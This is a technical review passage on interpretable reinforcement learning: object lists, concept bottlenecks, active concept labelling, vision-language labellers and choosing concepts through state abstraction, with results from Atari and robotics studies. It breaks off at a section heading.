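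To test this reading, the researchers hid the opponent but left it playing. Only an agent that relied on seeing the opponent should play worse. SCoBots and pixel agents both fell to the level of random play. The pixel agents had learned the same shortcut, which their scores had not revealed. Heat maps of their decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible for Pong. A linear probe would have missed the problem too, because the opponent's height has a correlation of 0.996 with the ball's and alone predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

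To correct this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. It then played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden, and it scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. An agent can win without watching the opponent by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

Another correction left the opponent on the list and added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either. The extra reward also sped up learning, because a beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

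The researchers formed a suspicion by reading the tree, then confirmed it by hiding the opponent in the game. They could have run this test without the tree, but the tree showed them which of the many things in the game to hide.

### Rewards built from relations

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey. Agents learned to punch monkeys on the lowest floor instead, because that earns more points. The researchers used the positions on the object list to add a reward for moving towards the joey, and the guided agent then completed the level.

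In the game Skiing, the agent receives its reward for passing gates only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to learn which moves earned the reward. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. After they added a reward for speed, the agent skied down the slope and its score reached about 83% of the way from a random player's score to a human's.

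These results show that named relations make it easy to write a new reward, though the first attempt may not be good. They are weaker evidence about the representation itself, because the pixel agents didn't receive the extra rewards.

### What happens when detection is imperfect

All the agents in the table received object lists taken from the console's memory. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues dropped each object from the list 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Neural networks trained on these noisy lists learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

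That is a demanding test for velocities, because subtracting two positions that each have an error of 3 pixels gives an error of about 4.2 pixels, more than the ball moves along either axis in the example above. But the researchers report this test only for the neural networks, so it is unclear how well the readable trees perform with noise. The errors were also independent of what was on the screen, whereas real detectors can make the same mistake every time.

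In another test, the researchers removed the relations and left only the objects' properties. A neural network can compute distances itself, so the networks did clearly worse in only one game, Seaquest. The trees did worse in six of the nine games. Relations therefore matter mainly for the readable version of the agent.

Grandien and colleagues replaced the memory-based list with one that a network extracts from pixels. They trained SPACE, with the motion and continuity losses, on 2,048 short sequences from each game. A clustering algorithm sorted the detected objects into types by appearance, and a tracker matched them from frame to frame to obtain velocities. The researchers otherwise followed the SCoBot design but distilled the network into a set of rules instead of a tree. For example, a rule might move the paddle up if the vertical distance is greater than 5 and the ball's vertical velocity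 is at most 2. When several rules apply, the agent chooses an action by a vote among them.

The method is "end-to-end" in that it turns pixels into actions, but the researchers trained each part separately and told the system which areas of the screen to search. The table shows the setting that worked best for the complete method in each game, with averages over five episodes.

| Policy | Pong, true objects | Pong, learned objects | Boxing, true objects | Boxing, learned objects |
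|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 19.0 | 16.8 | 93.0 | 65.0 |
| Rules | 15.0 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 51.8 |

A pixel agent scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. The complete method came close to the pixel agent's score in Pong, but the result was fragile. In the other three settings tested, the rules with learned objects lost on average, scoring between −3.2 and −7.6.

In Boxing, the network scored 28 points lower with learned objects than with the true ones, even though detection was more accurate there than in Pong. A detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will play with it. In Skiing, detection was so poor that the researchers did not expect an agent to be able to rely on it. The system often classified trees as the skier, a systematic error unlike the random noise in the earlier test.

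The pipeline also makes the state harder to read. The list has a fixed number of places for each type of object. If there are too many objects, the system keeps those nearest to the player, and it fills the places of missing objects with zeros. A vertical distance of zero could therefore mean that the ball is level with the paddle or that the detector has failed to find it. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there were too many rules, with long and sometimes conflicting conditions. The rule set as a whole is hard to understand, even though every term in it has a name.

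### Does a list of objects prevent shortcuts?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on modified Atari games. The software, HackAtari, changes bytes in the console's memory while a game runs. In the modified Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Most of the changes make a game easier or alter only colours, so a player who understands the game should do at least as well as before.

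About 130 people practised one of 15 games and then played both the original and a modified version, and their average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the games. Most pixel agents scored far lower on the modified games. One trained with PPO went from winning Pong by 18 points to losing by 15. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent tested, at 20%. Agents that used lists of objects were unaffected by changes of colour, as expected, but they too lost much of their score in most games with changed rules or behaviour. The researchers conclude that representing a game as objects helps but is not enough.

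*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), reports a less favorable result for object lists. The researchers trained agents on several kinds of input that contain the same objects. One was a list of the objects' positions and other properties. The others were images in which they blacked out everything except the objects, or replaced each object with a plain rectangle. All the agents won the original Pong 21–0. The table gives their average scores in the modified versions.

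| Input | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | −4.4 | not reported |
| List of objects | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| Image with only the objects visible | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Image with objects as white rectangles | 11.3 | 21.0 |

The agent with the list lost every point when the opponent stood still, and did worse than the agent with ordinary pixels. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the pixel agent did better because its convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels. The ball is next to the agent's paddle at the moment of a return, so the network tends to connect the two. A list lacks this spatial arrangement, so the agent can use the opponent's height as easily as the ball's.

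The researchers argue from this that fixing the Pong shortcut doesn't require a symbolic list, and they are right about how the agent plays. But a masked image is still thousands of pixels fed into an ordinary network, so nobody can read the agent's reasons from it. An object list doesn't prevent shortcuts, but it lets a person find the misleading object and remove it, as happened in Pong.

### Positions relative to the player

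The choice of coordinates also affects what an agent learns from a list. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most agents receive each object's absolute position on the screen. If a reward lies five pixels to the player's right, the numbers are different at every place where this can happen, and the agent has to learn the same response many times. They subtract the position of an anchor object, usually the player, from every other position:

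$$\tilde p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}.$$

They treat velocities the same way. The distance between any two objects can still be computed, since $\tilde p_i - \tilde p_j = p_i - p_j$.

The researchers compared absolute and relative coordinates on 13 Atari games, with 40 million frames and five seeds. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, an agent given pixels scored 0.69. A simple network scored 0.62 with absolute positions and 0.77 with relative ones. A transformer, a network that can compare every object with every other, scored 0.54 with absolute positions and 1.10 with relative ones. A few games, such as Asterix, account for much of the transformer's larger gain. When the researchers shifted the whole picture slightly, the transformer lost half its score with absolute positions and about 1% with relative ones, while the pixel agent lost 88%.

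Relative positions also suit human readers, but they would lower a disentanglement score because each combines two true variables. A high score is therefore not always the right goal for a representation that people or agents have to use.

Someone still has to choose the anchor. In a test game where the agent had to catch a moving target, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object as the anchor, compared with 1.8 using absolute positions. These experiments also assumed perfect detection, and for Atari the objects again came from the console's memory. The transformer's input is easier to understand, but the transformer itself is no more readable than other networks.

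Other researchers use objects in world models so that an agent can predict how each object will move. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also breaks tasks down into interactions between objects, using a high-level and a low-level policy. But learning objects and control together remains difficult, as DLPWM's poor results against DreamerV3 showed.

### What a list of objects leaves out

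In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. An object list might show a ghost ten pixels to the left, but the danger depends on whether a wall is in between. OCAtari can't supply this information, because the console's memory doesn't contain the maze. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues name mazes and platforms as a limit of their method. An agent also needs different object properties in different games. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from harmless ones.

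An agent can nevertheless play well without seeing the maze. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues blacked out the walls and left only the objects, and their agent scored 5,880, compared with 3,174 for an agent that saw the full image. The maze's layout doesn't change, so an agent can learn from experience where it can and can't go. That knowledge is in the policy's weights, not in the state, so a person who reads the state can't tell why the agent turned a corner.

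Such knowledge also becomes wrong when the layout changes. The same researchers hid the riverbanks in River Raid, a game where the player flies a jet along a river. In the original game, the agent that saw only objects scored 7,939 and the pixel agent scored 7,849. On a river with a different course, the pixel agent kept 85% of its score and the object agent kept 37%.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues suggest combining the object list with the image so that a path-finding algorithm could find routes through a maze. The distance to a ghost could then be measured in steps along the corridors, which is closer to what a human player would want to know. But a designer would have to realise in advance that the agent needs this relation and write the function that computes it.

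## How does an agent learn concepts that people have named?

The object-based agents described above mostly relied on the console's memory and hand-written functions. But some concepts, such as "the opponents are attacking from the left", are hard to define with a formula. An agent can instead learn these concepts from examples. People or software label a set of frames with the value of each concept, and a network learns to predict the values for new frames.

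### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this method for classifying images. A concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into a list of named values, and a second network $f$ turns the list into an answer:

$$\hat y = f(g(x)).$$

The second network does not take the image as input. In one task, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. In another, it identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

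There are three ways to train the two networks. Suppose a concept predictor for Pong always places the ball three rows too low. If the two networks train separately, $f$ learns from the true heights, so it will put the paddle three rows off when it has to rely on the predictor. If they train in sequence, $f$ learns from the finished predictor's output and can correct for the error. If they train jointly, the predictor can also change to suit $f$, because both minimise a single loss:

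$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x), c\big).$$

Here $L_Y$ is the error in the answer, $L_C$ is the error in the concepts, $c$ holds the true concept values, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept error counts. With $\lambda$ near zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer needn't match the concepts.

| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Share of birds misidentified |
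|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| In sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, but increased it by a few percentage points on the birds. Its advantage is that a person can correct a concept and see the answer change. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

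Correcting the predicted concepts worked best after separate training, because a jointly trained policy can learn to compensate for errors in them. In Pong, for example, a policy that has learned to compensate for a three-row error will be three rows off when someone enters the true height. In one jointly trained X-ray model with a low $\lambda$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. Joint training can therefore improve the answers while making the concepts match their names less closely.

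### From classifier to agent

In reinforcement learning, the second network is the policy, so $\pi(o) = f(g(o))$ for an observation $o$. Nobody supplies the right action, so the reinforcement learning loss takes the place of $L_Y$:

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda\, L_C.$$

A simulator can supply the true concept values during training even if the finished agent will have only a camera. In *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Lanier, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this loss, treating the entire true state as the list of concepts. Their agents saw short sequences of images in six simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Those trained jointly learned faster than end-to-end agents in five of the six tasks.

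The researchers also tried the other two schedules. Policies trained first on the true state nearly always did poorly, because their training had included no prediction errors. Training the predictor first and then freezing it was also worse than joint training in most cases, although it did as well or better in some settings of two tasks.

The method can also give the policy $K$ extra unlabeled numbers, in case the named variables leave something out. These rarely helped, except in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. There, the policy with only named variables did worse than an end-to-end agent, and adding two extra numbers improved it.

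As evidence of readability, Lanier and colleagues report that their state predictions were much closer to the truth than the hidden layer of an end-to-end agent. For the pole on a cart, the mean squared error was 0.20 for their predictions and 56 for the hidden layer. The first figure is useful, but the second means little because nothing in an end-to-end agent's training ties its hidden values to the scale or order of the true variables.

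### Concepts in a game of tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when someone corrects an agent's concepts during play. A team of robots defended a location against attackers, and each side could tag opponents out of the game. The defenders learned five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was in range, which opponent to pursue, the attackers' strategy (left, right or random), and each opponent's relative direction and distance.

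One version of the agent had only these concepts. Another had the first three kinds of concept plus a channel of unlabelled numbers, 23 of them in the two-against-two game. The researchers partly removed correlations between the channel and the concepts, so that the channel would be less likely to duplicate them. The table shows the share of games that the defenders won.

| Game | No concepts | All five concepts | Three concepts and a channel |
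|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 83% | 51% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 74% | 55% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 78% | 32% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Same, with concepts corrected | – | 95% | 0% |

In simulation, learning the concepts clearly helped. The channel partly made up for missing concepts. Without it, an agent with the same three concepts won only 23% of two-against-two games, though its results varied widely between training runs.

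The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the concept predictor failed. The fully labelled agent chose the wrong opponent to pursue 92% of the time, compared with 20% in simulation. When a program replaced every wrong concept with the true value, its wins rose from 25% to 95%. This is strong evidence that the fault lay in the predictor and not in the policy, even though the robots played only 20 games per condition. (The agent without concepts won 35% by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did.)

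Corrections did not help the agent with the channel. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the channel also carried information distorted by the move to real robots, which nobody could correct. But the missing concepts alone may explain the failure. When the researchers corrected only range, target and strategy in the fully labelled agent, it won just 20% of its games.

The researchers also forced concepts to false values. When they set the range concept to "in range", the agents tagged much more often, and when they set the strategy to "left", the defenders moved to that side. The policy therefore acted on these concepts. But the agents received positions, velocities and orientations as input, so the study doesn't show that agents can learn such concepts from images. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied concept bottlenecks to teams of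 agents that learn the values of actions, and its method also allows corrections during play.

### Why an agent wastes labels

Joint training needs the concept values for every frame the agent trains on, about 10 million frames in Pong. This is a problem if people have to supply the values instead of a simulator. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) report that one person labelled 5,500 frames of a racing game in under an hour, answering three yes-or-no questions about each. At that speed, 10 million frames would take about 1,800 hours, and labelling exact positions would presumably take longer.

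Labelling a few thousand frames at the start and training on those takes less work, but it causes two problems. One is that the agent's experience changes as it improves, unlike the fixed set of pictures used to train an image classifier. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so its early frames contain few long rallies. Once it can sustain a rally, it reaches situations for which its concept predictor has no labels.

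The other problem is that neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the ball moves two rows between frames, labelling 20 consecutive frames teaches the predictor little more than labelling a few.

### LICORICE

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method that spreads a fixed budget of labels over several rounds of training. In Pong, the budget was 5,000 labelled frames over five rounds. Each round works as follows.

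The current policy plays the game, and the method keeps each frame with probability 0.1, so the frames it keeps are usually some distance apart. It stops when it has 4,000 candidates, four times as many as it can label in the round.

To choose among them, it trains five separate concept predictors on the labels collected so far and looks for frames on which they disagree. For concepts with a fixed set of values, the disagreement is

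$$\alpha(o) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g_i(o) = c\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of predictors and the sum counts those that chose value $c$. If three of the five place the ball at row 100, one at row 101 and one at row 130, the disagreement is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. For continuous concepts, the method uses the variance of the predictions. It buys labels for the frames with the most disagreement, 200 at a time, and retrains the five predictors after each purchase.

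The method then trains the agent's own concept predictor on all the labels collected so far, freezes it, and trains the policy on its output with PPO. The improved policy collects the frames for the next round. In the hardest games, the method also trains a new policy from scratch in the last round, with a penalty for differing too much from the old one, because the old policy's weights can get stuck early.

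*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) presents a related method that requests the concept labels with the highest expected information gain, but it trains a model of human preferences instead of a policy.

### Results in five environments

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on images from five environments:

- PixelCartPole, a pole on a cart, with four continuous concepts: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.
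- DoorKey, the grid game with a key and a door, with 12 concepts, such as the key's position and whether the door is open.
- DynamicObstacles, a small grid with two moving balls to avoid, with 11 concepts.
- Boxing, with eight concepts: the positions of both boxers in two successive frames.
- Pong, with seven concepts: the ball's height relative to the agent's paddle, its horizontal position, its two velocities, and the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

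Three simpler strategies had the same labelling budgets. One labelled the first frames the agent saw, another labelled frames at random intervals, and the third chose frames by disagreement but used its whole budget at the start. The researchers also trained an agent with the joint loss and unlimited labels, as Zabounidis and colleagues had done.

The table gives each agent's return as a share of the return of an agent trained on the true concepts, with the concept error in brackets. The error is the share of wrong values, except in PixelCartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

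| Environment (labelled frames) | First frames | Random frames | Disagreement at the start | LICORICE | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (500) | 0.23 (0.10) | 0.34 (0.07) | 0.36 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.01) |
| DoorKey (300) | 0.46 (0.46) | 0.89 (0.27) | 0.76 (0.39) | 0.99 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| DynamicObstacles (300) | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.00) |
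| Boxing (3,000) | 0.87 (0.32) | 0.96 (0.14) | 0.83 (0.20) | 1.00 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Pong (5,000) | 0.98 (0.54) | 0.94 (0.60) | 0.94 (0.57) | 1.00 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.00) |

LICORICE matched the returns of agents that used between 1 million and 15 million labels. Each label covers every concept in a frame, so 300 labels in DoorKey contain 3,600 values. The labels came from the games' code or memory, so the experiments show how few almost perfect labels an agent needs, but not how well it learns from people, who make mistakes. People probably could not label a paddle's jerk by eye, either.

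An agent can get a high return even when its concepts are inaccurate. In Pong, with only 1,000 labels, LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum return although 65% of its concept values were wrong. A ball position that is off by one counts as wrong, and a policy can play well with such small errors. But someone reading those values wouldn't know how far off they were, so the average size of the errors would be more useful here than the share of exact matches.

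The list of concepts for Pong leaves out the opponent, but the shortcut through the opponent's paddle is still possible because the concept predictor sees the whole screen and could infer the ball's height from that paddle.

To find out which parts of LICORICE mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. Using a single round reduced the return in PixelCartPole from 1.00 to 0.53. In DoorKey, keeping consecutive frames reduced the return from 0.99 to 0.78, and labelling frames without regard to disagreement reduced it to 0.82. In Boxing, removing any single part made little difference to the return.

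In DynamicObstacles, choosing frames to label without regard to disagreement reduced the return to 0.58, and Ye and colleagues conclude that choosing frames well matters most in this environment. That conclusion is doubtful because the concept error in those runs was still 0.00, so poor concepts can't explain the low return. The return also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.53.

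The researchers also corrupted the concepts in four of the environments and then corrected them one by one. The return rose as they corrected more, so the policies depend on the concepts. In DoorKey, changing only whether the door was open changed the agent's next action.

### Can a vision-language model do the labelling?

Some concept bottlenecks for images don't need human labels, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still cites the cost of labelling as a reason to use them. Another option is to get the labels from a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the same frames and budgets.

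| Environment | GPT-4o's labelling error | Return with its labels |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| DoorKey | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Boxing | about 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Pong | 0.87 | 0.13 |

GPT-4o's labels were useful in the two grid games, where each position has only a few possible values. GPT-4o failed in the Atari games, even though its answers in Boxing counted as correct if they were within five pixels of the true value. More labels did not reliably help, because a poor labeller also adds more errors.

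In PixelCartPole, GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.01 for the pole's angle and 0.63 for its angular velocity. The angle error is small partly because the angle only ranges from −0.21 to 0.21. If it were spread evenly over that range, always answering zero would give an error of about 0.015.

Newer models do better on positions. In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) asked three models to list the objects and their coordinates in frames from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, including some chosen to be hard. Claude 4 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.72, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.19 and GPT-4o 0.12. Enlarging the frames raised Claude's score in Pong from 0.28 to 0.58.

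Baghel and Chopra then had the models play, giving them the frame and the coordinates they had listed. In Pong, Claude's average score rose from −16 with the frame alone to −3, close to the −1 it achieved with true coordinates. In Space Invaders, GPT-4o's average score fell from 130 to 65. Wrong coordinates can therefore lower a model's score, although these averages come from only two runs.

Motion is still difficult for more recent models. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 multiple-choice questions about what is visible in Atari frames and 20 about how things move, such as whether a target is going left or right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its low reasoning setting, answered 100% of the questions about visible objects correctly and 69% of those about motion. GPT-5.4 scored 91% and 74%. Claude Opus 4.6, at its high setting, did better on motion (72%) than on visible objects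 (65%). More reasoning did not consistently help. The motion questions are also easier than labelling Pong, which requires the ball's speed as well as its direction.

A practical remedy is to have the model label only positions and compute velocities by subtracting successive positions, as the object-based agents do. This works only if the position labels are accurate.

Yes-or-no concepts are easier to label, but their scores can be misleading. In the racing game, Schmid and Frosio compared GPT-5.4's answers with a person's. Its F1 score was 0.81 for whether the car was in the middle of the road, 0.93 for whether it was moving forward and 0.70 for whether it was hitting a barrier. But the car was moving forward in about 87% of frames, so a labeller that always answered yes would also score 0.93.

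They improved the labels by fitting a linear formula to a small set of the person's answers. The formula combined the model's answers to all three questions, which can help because the answers are related. For example, a car hitting a barrier is rarely in the middle of the road. The F1 score rose to 0.90 for the middle of the road and 0.76 for barriers. The researchers note that GPT-5.4's terms of service forbid using its output to train other AI models, so they recommend open models such as Qwen3.5, although it was much worse at detecting barriers.

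In *GRAIL* (2026), a language model writes functions that define relations such as "left", rather than labelling frames. These functions, which a designer would otherwise have to write, guide the agent as it learns what each relation means in a particular game. Someone still has to decide which concepts the agent should learn, a task that *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to automate.

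### Concepts as a hint instead of a bottleneck

If labels are unreliable, a designer can use them to guide learning without making the policy depend on them. *CDE* (Concept-Driven Exploration; Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. A language model reads the task, such as "open the microwave door", and names the object to find, such as the door handle. A vision-language system then marks the pixels that belong to the object, and this mask is the concept.

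The policy doesn't receive the mask. The encoder turns the camera image into a list of unnamed numbers, and the policy acts on these. A separate network must reconstruct the mask from the same numbers, so the encoder learns to represent the object. The training loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{critic}} + \beta L_{\text{mask}},$$

where $L_{\text{critic}}$ is the error in the agent's estimates of future reward, $L_{\text{mask}}$ is the error in the reconstructed mask, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The agent also earns a bonus when the mask error is high. The error tends to be high in views of the object that the agent has rarely seen, so the bonus encourages it to explore around the object.

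In five simulated tasks, CDE tolerated bad masks. When the researchers corrupted the masks to 25% accuracy, CDE still succeeded at least 70% of the time in every task, while an agent that received the masks as input fell to 30% in one task. With masks from the vision-language system, CDE did better than all the alternatives in four of the five tasks. One of these four was turning a knob, where the masks had almost no overlap with the real object (0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1), so CDE's success there can hardly have come from learning where the knob was. On a real robot arm, CDE lifted an object in eight of ten attempts without further training.

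The policy in CDE can ignore a bad mask, which makes CDE robust but also means that a person can't tell from the mask why the policy chose an action. The only readable fact that directly affects the policy's input is whether the object appears to be in view. The encoder produces one list for when the object is in view and another for when it isn't, and the number of pixels in the predicted mask determines which list the policy receives.

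## Which concepts does the agent need?

A designer who wants a policy to act on named concepts must first choose the concepts. Each one requires labelled data to learn and gives people more to read, which is a reason to keep the list short. But if all the concepts have the same values in two situations, the policy can't distinguish between them.

For example, a Pong agent that receives only the concepts "ball above paddle" and "ball moving towards the agent" can't tell a ball heading for row 130 from one heading for row 70. Adding the concept "ball moving down" would solve this.

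### Which situations may look the same?

A list of concepts acts as a state abstraction, which groups states that the agent treats as the same. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, by Raman, Milani and Fang, uses this idea to choose concepts automatically. The method depends on a rule for which states may share a group.

If states are grouped whenever they share an optimal action, the concepts are $\pi^*$-sufficient, but the agent may still fail to learn the optimal policy. Jong and Stone (2005) give an example with two consecutive choices in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. At the first choice, one action gives no reward and leads to state A, while the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B. Both actions give 3 in A, but in B one gives 0 and the other gives 1. The best total is 3, through A. A and B can share a group because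 the action that gives 1 in B is also optimal in A. But then both first actions appear to lead to the same state, so the agent learns to take the one with the immediate reward and gets a total of 2.

Grouping states by expected return doesn't work either. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent one step from its goal on a number line. Its expected return is the same whether the goal is to the left or the right, but it has to move left in one case and right in the other.

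A safer rule compares the values of all the actions. The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any single action:

$$D(s, s') = \max_a |Q(s, a) - Q(s', a)|.$$

Let $g(s)$ be the list of concept values in state $s$. The abstraction error $\varepsilon$ is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the concepts fail to separate:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{s, s' :\, g(s) = g(s')} D(s, s').$$

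If $\varepsilon$ is 0 for the optimal action values, the concepts are $Q^*$-sufficient.

This rule can keep more than the agent needs. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes a small grid world with four variables: horizontal position, vertical position, a colour and a counter. The horizontal position alone determines the best action. The two positions together also determine that action's value, and they are enough for standard planning methods to find the optimal policy. Preserving the value of every action also requires the colour, but only because the colour sets the cost of changing it, which the agent never needs to do.

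### How much can a poor list cost?

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on the loss. Treat each group as one state, with the average rewards and transitions of its members, and let $\pi_g$ be the best policy for this simplified problem. Then for every state $s$,

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_g}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

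where $V^*$ is the expected return of the optimal policy and $V^{\pi_g}$ that of $\pi_g$ in the original problem.

The proof adds up the errors from grouping, which can shift an action's estimated value by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, or $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over all future steps after discounting. When the agent compares two actions, both estimates can be off by this much, so its choice can be worse than the best one by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It can make this mistake at every step, which multiplies the possible loss by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

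An example from Raman and colleagues shows how loose this limit can be. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a ring. The agent can stay or move one place in either direction. It earns 1 for each step it begins in an odd state and 0 for each step it begins in an even one, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best policy is to stay in odd states and move from even ones. Its return is $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ from an odd state and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from an even one, which averages 9.5 over the four starting states.

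| State | Value of staying | Value of moving either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 8.1 | 9 |

Suppose the agent receives only one yes-or-no concept. If that concept is "even", states 1 and 3 form one group and states 2 and 4 form the other. States in the same group have identical action values, so $\varepsilon$ is 0, and the agent can still earn 9.5.

With the concept "divisible by three", state 3 stands alone and the other three states share a group. The agent's best policy is then to stay in state 3 and move right from the others. Moving right is a mistake only in state 1, where the agent should stay. Starting from state 1, it passes through state 2 to state 3, for a return of $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$ instead of 10. Starting from state 4, it passes through state 1 and earns 8.19 instead of 9. The average return over the four starting states is about 9.1.

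States 1 and 2 differ by 1.9 in the value of staying, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.9 and the limit on the loss is $2 \times 1.9 / 0.1^2 = 380$. The largest actual loss is 0.9. No policy in this ring can lose more than 10, so a limit of 380 is no help.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit becomes useless once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$. This threshold is 0.05 in the ring, and only 0.005 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The theorem guarantees that a list with $\varepsilon = 0$ loses nothing, but it rarely gives a useful estimate for an imperfect list. It also doesn't guarantee that, of two lists, the one with the smaller $\varepsilon$ will earn more.

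Abel and colleagues measured the actual loss by grouping states more and more coarsely in a small version of Taxi, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The policy lost nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached 0.025, where the limit on the loss is already 20, the highest return possible. Beyond that, its return fell sharply. They suggest that this is typical of tasks with a goal, because an agent that loses one critical distinction may never reach the goal. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly optimal policies, the return fell gradually. Depending on the task, removing another concept from a list may thus barely reduce the return or eliminate nearly all of it.

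### Choosing the list automatically

Raman and colleagues call their algorithm Decision-Relevant Selection, or DRS. It needs a trained agent, a set of candidate yes-or-no concepts, and a limit $k$ on how many to keep. The trained agent plays for 200,000 steps, and a neural network estimates the value of each action in the states it visits. DRS then looks for the $k$ concepts that leave the smallest total Q-distance between states in the same group:

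$$\min_{g} \sum_{s, s' :\, g(s) = g(s')} D(s, s').$$

The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the trained agent acts differently. If no list of concepts can do this, DRS lowers the requirement five percentage points at a time.

In the ring, "even" leaves the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 unseparated, with a total Q-distance of 0. "Divisible by three" leaves 1–2, 1–4 and 2–4 unseparated, with a total of 1.9 + 1.9 + 0 = 3.8. It separates only two of the four pairs that need different actions. DRS would therefore choose "even".

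Trying every list is impossible for larger problems. In Pong, the researchers chose 57 of 228 candidates, which allows more than $10^{54}$ lists. They prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In practice, DRS finished in under ten minutes, partly because only 1,951 combinations of concept values occurred during play.

A stricter version of the algorithm provably finds the list with the smallest $\varepsilon$, because it must separate the pairs with the largest Q-distances first. The researchers dropped this requirement in their experiments because it lowered the return in CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version they tested, which minimises a sum over pairs instead of the largest distance.

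Another version, DRS-log, allows for errors in the concept predictor. Suppose two states differ in one concept, which the predictor gets right with probability $\delta$. Its predictions for the two states differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$. At 95% accuracy, a single concept fails to separate the states 9.5% of the time. At 85% accuracy it fails 25.5% of the time, but two such concepts both fail only 6.5% of the time. DRS-log therefore favours concepts that are predicted accurately, or several concepts that separate the same states. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and it counts two wrong predictions as a success even though the policy then acts in each state as if it were the other.

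### Results in five environments

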